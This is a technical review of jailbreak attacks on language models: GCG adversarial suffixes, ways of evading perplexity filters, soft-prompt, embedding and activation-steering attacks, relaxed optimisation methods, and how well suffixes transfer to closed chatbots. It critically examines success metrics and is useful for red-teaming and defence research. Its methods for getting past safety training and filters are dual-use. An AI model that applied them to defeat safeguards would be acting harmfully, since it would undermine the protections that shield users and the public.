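On Llama 2, a single universal suffix that Zou and colleagues had optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of new ones, but suffixes optimised separately for each request succeeded on only 56%. An attacker could use the universal suffix on any single request, so the best suffix for that request must work at least as well. Unless the requests in the two tests differed greatly in difficulty, GCG must have failed to find suffixes that would have worked, as ARCA and GBDA had before it.

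GCG adds little to earlier methods. Zou and colleagues argue that nobody built such an attack sooner because researchers had concentrated on text classifiers, where fooling the model with a string of junk proves little.

### Cost, gibberish and perplexity filters

GCG requires a lot of computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report that optimising a universal suffix takes 513,000 model evaluations across two models. This matches 500 steps if each step takes one gradient and 512 candidate runs on each model. One to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image classifier, so Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation. They propose measuring attackers by how much computation they can use rather than by how far they change the input, since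 nobody inspects a chatbot's prompts and an attacker has little reason to keep the changes small. However, an attacker only has to optimise a universal suffix once, and each later use takes no more computation than an ordinary query.

The suffixes are also mostly gibberish, because the loss doesn't reward fluent text. However, Zou and colleagues found a readable instruction in one suffix to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in it, which is close to what they were optimising for.

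Gibberish is easy to detect with a language model. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{ppl} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if the probability is one in ten thousand, the perplexity is 10,000. A filter can reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. It can also check short windows of the prompt separately, so that a long fluent passage doesn't mask a short stretch of nonsense.

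Jain and colleagues tested both types of filter on five open-weight models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without suffixes, so that the filters let all of those requests through and would reject an attack only because of its suffix. At most 1% of GCG's prompts passed the plain filter on any model, and none passed the windowed one. But the plain filter also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter about 9%. When Guanaco was used to compute perplexity, the windowed filter rejected 16%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting one query in ten untenable for a real service, and suggested passing suspicious prompts on to other defences instead of discarding them.

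An attacker who knows about the filter can optimise for fluency as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all of the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and larger values of $\alpha$ made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate without a filter from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If passing the filter and succeeding are independent, about one attempt in six would do both.

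Jain and colleagues contrasted this with computer vision, where they would expect an optimiser to satisfy both goals easily. They claimed only that the defence held against the optimisers then available. Within weeks, *AutoDAN* (2023) described a gradient-based attack that produces readable suffixes, with a perplexity of 12 compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. A filter would have had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

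Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against attacks in readable language. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Such a filter is therefore a good defence against plain GCG, but not against optimised text in general.

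### Newer open models

Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023, and the versions in these tests had seven billion parameters. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three newer open-weight models. They used requests from Zou and colleagues' AdvBench collection and a separate set of requests for harmful code. They measured success in two ways, by counting answers that lacked a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and by asking GPT-4o whether each answer was actually harmful.

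| Model | Parameters | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o's judgment | Code requests, GPT-4o's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | not reported | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The choice of judge changed the result by about 30 percentage points. An answer can avoid every stock refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful, so success rates based only on checking for those phrases are probably too high.

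Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to GCG, probably because their loss is a more complicated function of the input and harder to minimise. Success rates do fall with size, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because the three models come from three developers, who trained them differently, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before answering. Tan and colleagues also used a much smaller search budget. They ran 200 steps with a batch of 100, or 20,000 candidates, compared with 256,000 in the original experiments on one model. That might be enough for a small model but not for a large one, in which case the 4.0% partly reflects the budget. They tried to compensate by sometimes accepting a swap that was not the best available, to help the search escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best setting of this variant scored 37.8% as judged by GPT-4o,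 no better than plain GCG.

A later experiment also found that the attack worked less well on newer and larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimised a universal suffix on 25 harmful requests and graded the answers for harmfulness. The average score was 0.286 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.049 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.026 for Qwen2.5-32B. The Qwen models wrote about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips, rather than simply refusing. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent this failure by repeating the request in the target, and a test that checks only for refusal phrases would count such answers as successful attacks. Again, the gap between the two developers' models was larger than the gap between the two sizes of Qwen2.5.

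Size gave no such protection against an automated attack that works through conversation. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested this attack on ten models. It succeeded at least 97% of the time against the standard modes of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). The most resistant of the ten was Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2. Reasoning before answering may therefore explain some of the resistance to GCG that Tan and colleagues attribute to GPT-OSS-20B's size.

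## Embedding attacks, and the problem of turning vectors back into text

GCG uses most of its computation to test candidate tokens. An attacker who can feed vectors directly into the model can skip those tests and follow the gradient in small steps until the loss is low. This takes far less computation, but the resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any text.

### Optimising the vectors

A *soft prompt* is a sequence of optimised embeddings that need not correspond to any tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended soft prompts of 1, 5 or 20 vectors to harmful requests and tested them on open-weight models with seven billion parameters. They kept the weights frozen and used the same kind of target as GCG, the opening words of a compliant answer. Each step updates the soft prompt $e_{\text{adv}}$ by

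$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}\left(F(e \,\|\, e_{\text{adv}}^{t}),\, y\right)\right).$$

Here $e$ is the embedded request, $\|$ joins the two sequences, $F$ is the model, $y$ is the target and $\alpha$ is the step size, which was 0.001. The attack repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' single step for images many times, with the sign reversed to lower the loss. Each step changes every number in every attacked vector, whereas a GCG step changes one token. A Llama 2 embedding has 4,096 numbers, so one step on a 20-vector soft prompt changes 81,920 of them.

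Schwinn and colleagues did not limit how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to know the model's worst behaviour and did not need to keep the change small. They tried five optimisers and found the signed version the most stable. In their 2023 paper, they had found that the attack also worked without the sign function but needed about ten times as many steps.

They measured success on individual requests in two ways. One counts only the first answer after the attack has triggered the target opening. The other is cumulative and counts a request as broken if any answer during the optimisation succeeds. They ran 200 steps and checked the answer after every tenth, so the cumulative measure allows about 20 tries.

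| Model | 1 vector, first answer | 1 vector, any answer | 20 vectors, first answer | 20 vectors, any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 53.8% | 89.4% | 68.5% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 93.7% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Mistral | 93.1% | 100% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama Guard | 94.6% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |

The paper's main text reports 100% cumulative success on every model except Vicuna, but its detailed results show 89.4% for a single vector on Llama 2. The figures for Llama 2 and Vicuna are the most informative, because Llama Guard is a safety classifier, not a chatbot, and the Mistral model is a base version without the safety training of a finished assistant.

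On Llama 2, the first-answer rates are close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG with a separate suffix for each request. The cumulative rates are much higher but come from many more tries. Both papers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Schwinn and colleagues also describe generating 100 tokens after the request, the soft prompt and the target. If the target opening was already in place when the model began to write, the rates partly measure how readily it continues an answer that has already started.

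The reduction in computation is less ambiguous. Schwinn and colleagues report that their attack uses four orders of magnitude less computation than comparable text attacks. This fits the gap between the roughly nine steps their attack needed and the maximum of 256,000 candidates GCG tests in its standard setup, although GCG often succeeds before testing them all.

One soft prompt can also work on many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised soft prompts on a quarter of their requests and tested them on the rest. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on at least 98.5% of the new requests at some point during optimisation, but the final vectors worked on only 67% to 90%, depending on the length of the soft prompt. Later steps made the attack worse because it had begun to overfit its target.

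### Recovering what a model was meant to forget

Some developers try to make a trained model *unlearn* particular material by training it further. Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to check whether the material was gone. They took a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter and asked it 55 questions with short answers. They optimized the soft prompts to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer. When asked for the village near Hogwarts without a soft prompt, the model described a made-up series about a wizard called Harry Snow, but under attack it gave the correct answer, Hogsmeade.

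The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, the unlearned version 3.6%, and the unlearned version under attack up to 30.9%. The attack was scored more leniently, so these figures don't show that it recovered nearly everything. The first two figures come from one answer per question, while the attack received credit if the right answer appeared at any of 100 steps. Its best version also read words out of the model's intermediate layers. With the final layer alone, the best result was 25.5%.

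Schwinn and colleagues also tried drawing 100 random answers to each question without any attack, which reached 27.8%. Anyone who kept asking could therefore recover much of the supposedly deleted knowledge. But a larger share of individual answers was correct when the attack triggered the opening, at 9.7% compared with 3.6% for random sampling.

They repeated the test with TOFU, a set of facts about fictitious people and books, which the model could not have learned elsewhere. They taught Llama 2 the facts, made it unlearn 1% of them and measured how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. The overlap score rose from 0.28 or less with ordinary prompts to between 0.49 and 0.54 under attack. However, an answer can share many words with the correct one and still be wrong.

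### Why test open-weight models this way

Schwinn and colleagues present the attack as a test for open-weight models because a person who has downloaded a model can feed it embedding vectors directly instead of typing text. Many kinds of misuse, such as mass-producing misinformation, need only the model and consumer hardware.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that soft prompts are useful even to attackers who could fine-tune the model to stop refusing, because soft prompts need fewer training steps, much less memory and no examples of harmful answers. Fifty steps of fine-tuning made Llama 2 comply with 88.8% of requests. A universal soft prompt matched this after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90.

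For a developer or auditor, soft prompts also have an advantage over fine-tuning, which might teach the model something new. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so if the target does not contain the answer, a correct answer probably comes from knowledge still in the model. This makes the attack more useful for checking whether unlearning worked than for predicting what a customer of a closed service could do.

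### Changing activations instead of the input

A soft prompt changes only the model's input, and every layer then computes its output normally. In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead changed the internal activations, using a method called SCAV (safety concept activation vector).

They recorded the activations that 140 harmful and 140 harmless instructions produced. At each layer, they then fitted a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart:

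$$P_m(e) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top e + b).$$

Here $e$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted values, and $P_m$ estimates the probability that the model treats the instruction as malicious. On Vicuna and Llama 2, the classifier was more than 95% accurate from the tenth or eleventh layer onwards. The attack makes the smallest shift that brings $P_m$ down to a threshold $P_0$ of 0.01%. Because the classifier is linear, there is an exact solution:

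$$\tilde{e} = e + \epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0) - b - w^\top e}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose $w^\top e + b$ is 3, which gives a probability of about 95%, and $\|w\|$ is 2. The threshold corresponds to a score of about −9.2, so $\epsilon$ is (−9.2 − 3)/2, or −6.1. The attack moves the activation 6.1 units in the direction the classifier associates with harmless instructions.

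SCAV is therefore continuous but not gradient-based. Once the classifiers exist, attacking each request takes only a little arithmetic while the model runs, with no loss to minimise. However, the attack has to change several layers. When Xu and colleagues changed only the tenth layer of Llama 2, the estimated probability rose again in later layers, but it stayed low when they changed four consecutive layers.

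They tested SCAV on two sets of 50 harmful requests, one from AdvBench and one from a similar collection called StrongREJECT. GPT-4 judged the smaller Llama 2's answers useful for 92% of the AdvBench requests and 96% of the StrongREJECT requests. Across seven open-weight models, the averages were 84% and 90%. SCAV also worked on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to unlearn harmful knowledge. On that model, 97.3% of SCAV's attempts avoided a refusal phrase, compared with only 8.3% of GCG's.

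Xu and colleagues also ran Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompts on the smaller Llama 2. The answers avoided refusal phrases on 56% and 64% of requests. These rates are far below the cumulative rates in *Soft Prompt Threats* but similar to its first-answer rates, so the number of tries may explain much of the disagreement. Only 40% and 38% of the answers were useful, and more than 60% had flaws such as repetition. Schwinn and colleagues had found that answers under attack had lower perplexity than normal ones, but repetitive text also has low perplexity, so this does not show that the answers were good.

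For closed models, Xu and colleagues instead used their classifier to guide a search over ordinary text, with a genetic algorithm that recombined and altered candidate prompts. They used the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to choose the prompts, then sent only the text to an April 2024 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 gave useful answers to 60% of the AdvBench requests and 22% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 0% and 10% for prompts from GCG. More than half of the answers to the SCAV prompts had language flaws.

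### Why the nearest token can be the wrong one

An attacker who has a soft prompt and needs text might replace each vector with the nearest token. To see why this can fail, suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and the loss is

$$L(x,y) = (x-1)^2 + 10(y-1)^2.$$

A continuous attack finds the point $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero, but no token has that embedding. The vocabulary has one token at $(1, 0.5)$, which is 0.5 away, and another at $(2,1)$, which is 1 away. Rounding picks the closer token, even though its loss is $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$ and the farther token's loss is only 1.

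Distance weights the two coordinates equally, but the loss is ten times more sensitive to errors in $y$. With only two tokens, the attacker could compute both losses and pick the better token. This is impractical for a 20-token suffix, because the best token at one position depends on the tokens at all the others.

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, rounded Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompts in this way. The resulting tokens succeeded on only 5% of requests on Llama 2 and 14% on Vicuna. Rounding only partly explains these low rates. Chacko and colleagues also required two judge models to agree that an answer was harmful, with a high score from one of them. Their step size was 0.1, 100 times the original, which may have moved the vectors further from any token.

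The unrounded vectors sometimes produce worse output than the rounded tokens. Chacko and colleagues give several examples from their attack in which the vectors made the model agree to the request and then repeat fragments of words, while the rounded tokens produced a coherent answer. They suggest that vectors far from any real embedding disrupt the model's writing.

### Relaxed attacks

A *relaxed attack* searches over continuous values and then converts the result to real tokens. The main methods differ in what they optimise and in how they keep the search close to values they can convert.

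GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), optimises a table of scores $\Theta$, with one score for every vocabulary token at every position. It adds random noise $g$ to the scores and turns them into weights with a function called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\right)}.$$

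The model receives the average of all the token embeddings using these weights, and gradient descent adjusts $\Theta$ to lower the average loss. At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so each sample is almost like real text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the full loss also favours fluency and similarity to an original text. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, GBDA adjusts 640,000 scores, and the 2021 paper describes the method as highly over-parameterised.

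PEZ optimises embeddings instead. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, designed it mainly to find text prompts for image generators, not to attack chatbots. It computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens $P'$ but applies it to a continuous copy $P$:

$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P'), \qquad P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P).$$

Keeping the continuous copy prevents the search from getting stuck. Suppose tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each step moves 0.1 to the right, starting from 0. An optimiser that rounds after every step returns to 0 each time. PEZ lets the steps accumulate, so after six of them the copy is at 0.6 and rounds to 1. The new token may still be a bad one, since the gradient is computed at the old token. PEZ is still used as an alternative to GCG, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explores it alongside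 unconstrained soft suffixes.

In Zou and colleagues' tests, GBDA and PEZ did far worse than GCG. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, argued that relaxation could work if the attacker controlled the error it introduces. Their version of PGD gives every position a list of token probabilities $X$ and updates it by

$$X \leftarrow \Pi\left(X - \alpha \nabla_X \mathcal{L}\right).$$

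The projection $\Pi$ turns the result back into valid probabilities by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero. For example, a step might produce (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), which adds up to 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each entry gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). The projection removes unpromising tokens altogether, and in one run it narrowed about 65,000 possibilities at each position to around ten.

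A mixture of two tokens can still have a low loss when neither token does. In the earlier example, suppose the vocabulary also has a token at $(1,1.5)$. An equal mixture of $(1,0.5)$ and $(1,1.5)$ is $(1,1)$, which has zero loss, but each token alone has a loss of 2.5. Geisler and colleagues therefore added a second projection that limits the spread of the probabilities, which they measured with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for the equal mixture.

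With a limit of 0.2, the best mixture consisting mainly of $(1,0.5)$ has a loss of 1.5, while the best consisting mainly of $(2,1)$ has a loss of about 0.8. The relaxed problem now favours the token that is better after rounding.

After every step, PGD also converts $X$ to real tokens by choosing the most probable token at each position, then computes the loss on those tokens. It returns the tokens with the lowest loss from the whole run, which may not be the last ones. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same check in a variant of PGD that computes the loss on answers sampled from the model.

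Chacko and colleagues' method, regularised relaxation, goes back to optimising embeddings. It adds a penalty for straying from the average token embedding $\bar{e}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i}\|e_i - \bar{e}\|^2.$$

Real token embeddings cluster around their average, so penalizing distance from that average keeps the optimized vectors in a region where tokens exist. At the end, the method replaces each vector with the nearest token.

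Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, returned to probabilities but multiplied them instead of subtracting from them:

$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n \odot \exp(-\eta \nabla F(x_n))}{z_n}.$$

Here $F$ is the loss, $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $z_n$ rescales the result to add up to one. At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, a derivative of −2 multiplies a token's probability by about 1.22 before the rescaling. Probabilities can't become negative under this rule, so PGD's projection is unnecessary.

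Biswas and colleagues found that the error from relaxation remained large even with Geisler and colleagues' limit on spread. They added two terms to the loss, including one that penalises positions where no token has a high probability. They also prove that, if the loss is smooth, the basic update converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof doesn't cover the more elaborate optimiser used in their experiments, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the loss after rounding.

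### How much they gain over GCG

Geisler and colleagues found that after 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, PGD had succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. They conclude that PGD can match GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. However, they had tuned PGD's settings on the same model, using 50 prompts and 128 trials. They also counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked a refusal phrase.

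Chacko and colleagues gave every gradient method 250 steps and tested them on 200 harmful requests from four collections. Biswas and colleagues used the same models and collections, and the two papers report identical figures for the older methods, so one table can show both sets of results. The table counts only answers that the judges rated considerably harmful.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Soft prompt, rounded | Regularised relaxation | Exponentiated gradient descent |
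|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 21.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 25.5% |
| Falcon | 45.5% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral | 45.0% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 60.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT | 42.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 39.0% |

PGD trails GCG on all five models here, although it had led on Vicuna in Geisler and colleagues' test. The number of steps each method was given explains at least part of the difference. In the original test, PGD ran about 28 steps a second and GCG about 0.3, so a minute allowed roughly 1,700 steps of PGD but only 18 of GCG. Here each method gets 250 steps. Which one looks better depends on whether the comparison fixes steps or time, which is what an attacker cares about. Chacko and colleagues also had to write their own version of PGD, because Geisler and colleagues had not released their code.

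Regularised relaxation has the largest gains over GCG. It at least doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Chacko and colleagues report that it was about two orders of magnitude faster. When they removed the regularisation penalty, the success rate fell from 48% to 17.5% on Vicuna but only from 31.5% to 26.5% on Llama 2, where GCG's was 10%. Other parts of the method, such as its optimiser or learning rate, must therefore account for most of the advantage on Llama 2.

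Exponentiated gradient descent beats GCG on four models, sometimes narrowly, but does worse on MPT. It also does worse than regularised relaxation on every model except Falcon, although it is newer and the two methods share several authors. Biswas and colleagues did not include regularised relaxation in their comparison.

Their results also show that a low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. The median loss fell almost to zero within 200 steps on every model, but only 14.5% of the attacks on Llama 2 produced a considerably harmful answer. The loss was probably measured on the relaxed input, before it was rounded to actual tokens. If so, much of the gap comes from rounding, and the rest comes from answers that begin as intended but turn out harmless.

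None of the three papers tested a closed model, but Chacko and colleagues tried their rounded suffixes on other open-weight models. Suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on 35% of requests to Mistral but only 8.5% of requests to Falcon.

### When the text turns into different tokens

Rounding gives the attacker a list of tokens, but a text interface accepts characters. The service's tokenizer splits those characters again, and the new tokens may differ from the ones the attacker optimised. Suppose an attack settles on "app" followed by "le". If the vocabulary has a token for "apple", the tokenizer will normally use that instead. The model then receives one embedding where the attacker planned two, and every later token moves one position earlier.

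The attack survives this step unchanged only if

$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(t)) = t,$$

where $t$ is the list of tokens. Ordinary text usually passes, because the tokens came from the tokenizer in the first place. Optimised strings are more likely to fail, because they put together tokens that rarely occur side by side. Even a small risk at each boundary adds up. If each of the 19 boundaries in a 20-token suffix had a 2% chance of changing, about a third of the suffixes would come out different.

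An attacker can decode each candidate to text, re-encode it, and discard those whose tokens change. This is easy in a method that tests complete candidates, such as GCG, and PGD could do the same each time it converts its probabilities to tokens. In a method that rounds only at the end, the problem may not show up until the search is over.

Some tokens have no typed equivalent. Several suffixes that Chacko and colleagues print contain the special token that marks the start of a text. Software that passes token numbers to the model can insert that token anywhere, but a well-configured chat service treats a typed copy of it as ordinary characters.

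If the target model uses a different tokenizer, it may split a suffix into different tokens even if the suffix passed a check against the source model's tokenizer. To transfer, the suffix therefore has to work despite changes in both its tokens and the model's weights.

### Who accepts vectors

An attacker could avoid rounding by sending the vectors themselves, but closed services don't normally accept them. Even if one did, its customers would not know the model's embedding table, and perhaps not even how many numbers each vector should contain.

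Companies that host open-weight models are a less clear case. An attacker can download the same weights and compute a soft prompt, and then needs only an interface that accepts it. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, accepts embeddings in place of text if the operator turns that option on, so some hosts may accept them. A commercial host has good reason to leave the option off, since embeddings would bypass any filter that reads the prompt. But leaving it off does little to prevent misuse of the model, because an attacker with suitable hardware can run the same weights without the host.

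## The 2023 claim that suffixes transfer to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

Zou and colleagues also reported that GCG suffixes built on open-weight models worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. If suffixes transferred dependably, an attacker could jailbreak a closed model with a few graphics cards and no access to its parameters. But the success rates in the paper range from 2% to 87%, depending on the target, and later researchers could reproduce only some of them.

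### How the transfer test worked

Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes with GCG on the same 25 harmful requests. Two came from separate runs on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. The third came from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. From each run they took the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps.

They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. The targets were March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1 (which the paper calls Claude 1) and Claude 2, and PaLM 2, the Google model behind Bard. For comparison, they also sent each request both alone and with an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's".

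| What the target received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
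| Ensemble: any of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the figures in the last row. For each request, the attacker tries the three suffixes and the joined version in turn, and the request counts as broken if any of them works. This is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but not of how often a single universal suffix works. The suffix built on all four source models succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% of requests to GPT-4.

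If the better Vicuna suffix, the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix and the joined version had succeeded independently on GPT-4, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix, so the suffixes must have tended to succeed on the same requests, which limited the benefit of trying several. Joining the suffixes lowered the success rate on GPT-4 because the model often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

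Zou and colleagues scored PaLM 2 more leniently than the other models. They set the GPT and Claude models to give their most likely answer, so each input produced one reply. For PaLM 2, they sampled eight random answers to each input and counted a success if any of them complied. A 36.1% success rate on that measure could mean that as few as 4.5% of the individual answers complied. With four suffixes, each request had up to 32 chances to succeed.

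The success rate on GPT-4 was already 8.0% with the request alone. The suffix built on all four models raised it by about 21 percentage points, which was only 16 points more than the simple "Sure, here's" instruction achieved. On GPT-3.5, the same suffix added nearly 46 points over the request alone.

The headline success rates also vary within the paper. The introduction gives up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. The overview of the results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, which puts GPT-4 below half. The table's figures are safer to cite because it shows how each one was obtained.

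The evidence for transfer to Claude 2 is weak. The attack succeeded on eight of 388 requests, or 2.1%. The paper includes a screenshot of a harmful answer from Claude 2, but the researchers had first led the chatbot through a word game that substituted other words for key terms in the request. The screenshot therefore shows that a suffix could work with a person's help, but not that it transferred by itself. Zou and colleagues suggest that a content filter in Claude's chat interface may have blocked some attempts before they reached the model.

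Rewording requests by hand also raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each request that had failed, and the attack then worked on nearly all of them. The success rate with a fixed set of suffixes therefore understates what someone willing to edit the request could have achieved.

### Two warning signs in the original paper

Zou and colleagues tracked transfer while GCG was optimising a suffix on the Vicuna and Guanaco models. In the first half of the run, the loss dropped sharply and the success rate on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss flattened out and transfer began to fall, which they took as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the source models. An attacker who keeps the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore pick one that transfers worse than an earlier version. To find the best stopping point, the attacker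 would have to test suffixes on the target during optimisation.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" also warned that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which could make GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target. If so, the high success rate on GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to how well the suffixes work on models unrelated to Vicuna.

The choice of source models seems to have mattered a lot. Adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. However, only one suffix came from the larger group of models, so the changes could also be due to chance in that run.

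### How refusal phrases inflate the success rate

Zou and colleagues count an attack as a success if the reply is a reasonable attempt to comply, which may require human judgment to decide. Their published code uses a simpler rule and counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, as *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a defence against jailbreaks, explains. The list has 13 phrases for open-weight models and about 50 for closed models.

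Such a list can miss a refusal that uses unusual wording. In one test by other researchers, Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, replied "I am unable to provide information related to harmful or illegal activities." That reply would count as a successful jailbreak under the shorter list but not under the longer one, which includes the word "illegal".

A harmless answer can also pass. When the same researchers asked another open-weight model, Starling, for advice on shoplifting, it began with "Sure" and then gave tips on avoiding stealing, such as writing a shopping list. The suffix produced the opening that GCG optimises for, but not the answer the attacker wanted.

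The size of the error depends on how well the attack works. Let $h$ be the share of replies that are really harmful, $m$ the share of those that contain a listed phrase anyway, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that contain none. Then

$$\text{measured ASR} = h(1-m) + (1-h)f.$$

If $m$ is 5% and $f$ is 20%, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time scores 27.5%, nearly three times its true rate, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 87.5%, slightly below its true rate. Phrase matching therefore inflates the measured success rate most for weak attacks, and transfer attacks are often weak.

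Subtracting the unattacked rate corrects only part of this. GPT-3.5 scored 1.8% without a suffix, which suggests that its ordinary refusals nearly always contained a listed phrase. But a gibberish suffix can change how a model declines, as when GPT-4 asked for clarification. The longer list includes "a bit unclear", which would catch one wording of such a request, but a request worded differently would count as a successful attack.

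The longer list can also cause the opposite error. It includes "illegal", "legally" and "creativity", so a harmful answer that warns the reader about the law counts as a refusal. The published percentages alone are not enough to work out the true rates for closed models, but Tan and colleagues' results on small open-weight models suggest that the error can be large.

### The retest on thirteen open-weight models

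Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer more widely in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimised three suffixes on each of the original paper's three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tried all nine suffixes on 13 open-weight models.

They replaced the phrase list with the classifier Llama Guard and reported how much each suffix added to the unattacked rate:

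$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\right).$$

If a model gives harmful answers to 16% of requests without a suffix and 36% with one, the gain is 20 percentage points. If the suffix makes the model safer, the gain is recorded as zero. To check the classifier, Llama Guard, the researchers graded 256 replies themselves and found agreement of 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard can still overstate success, because it flags any toxic reply as harmful, even one that does not answer the request.

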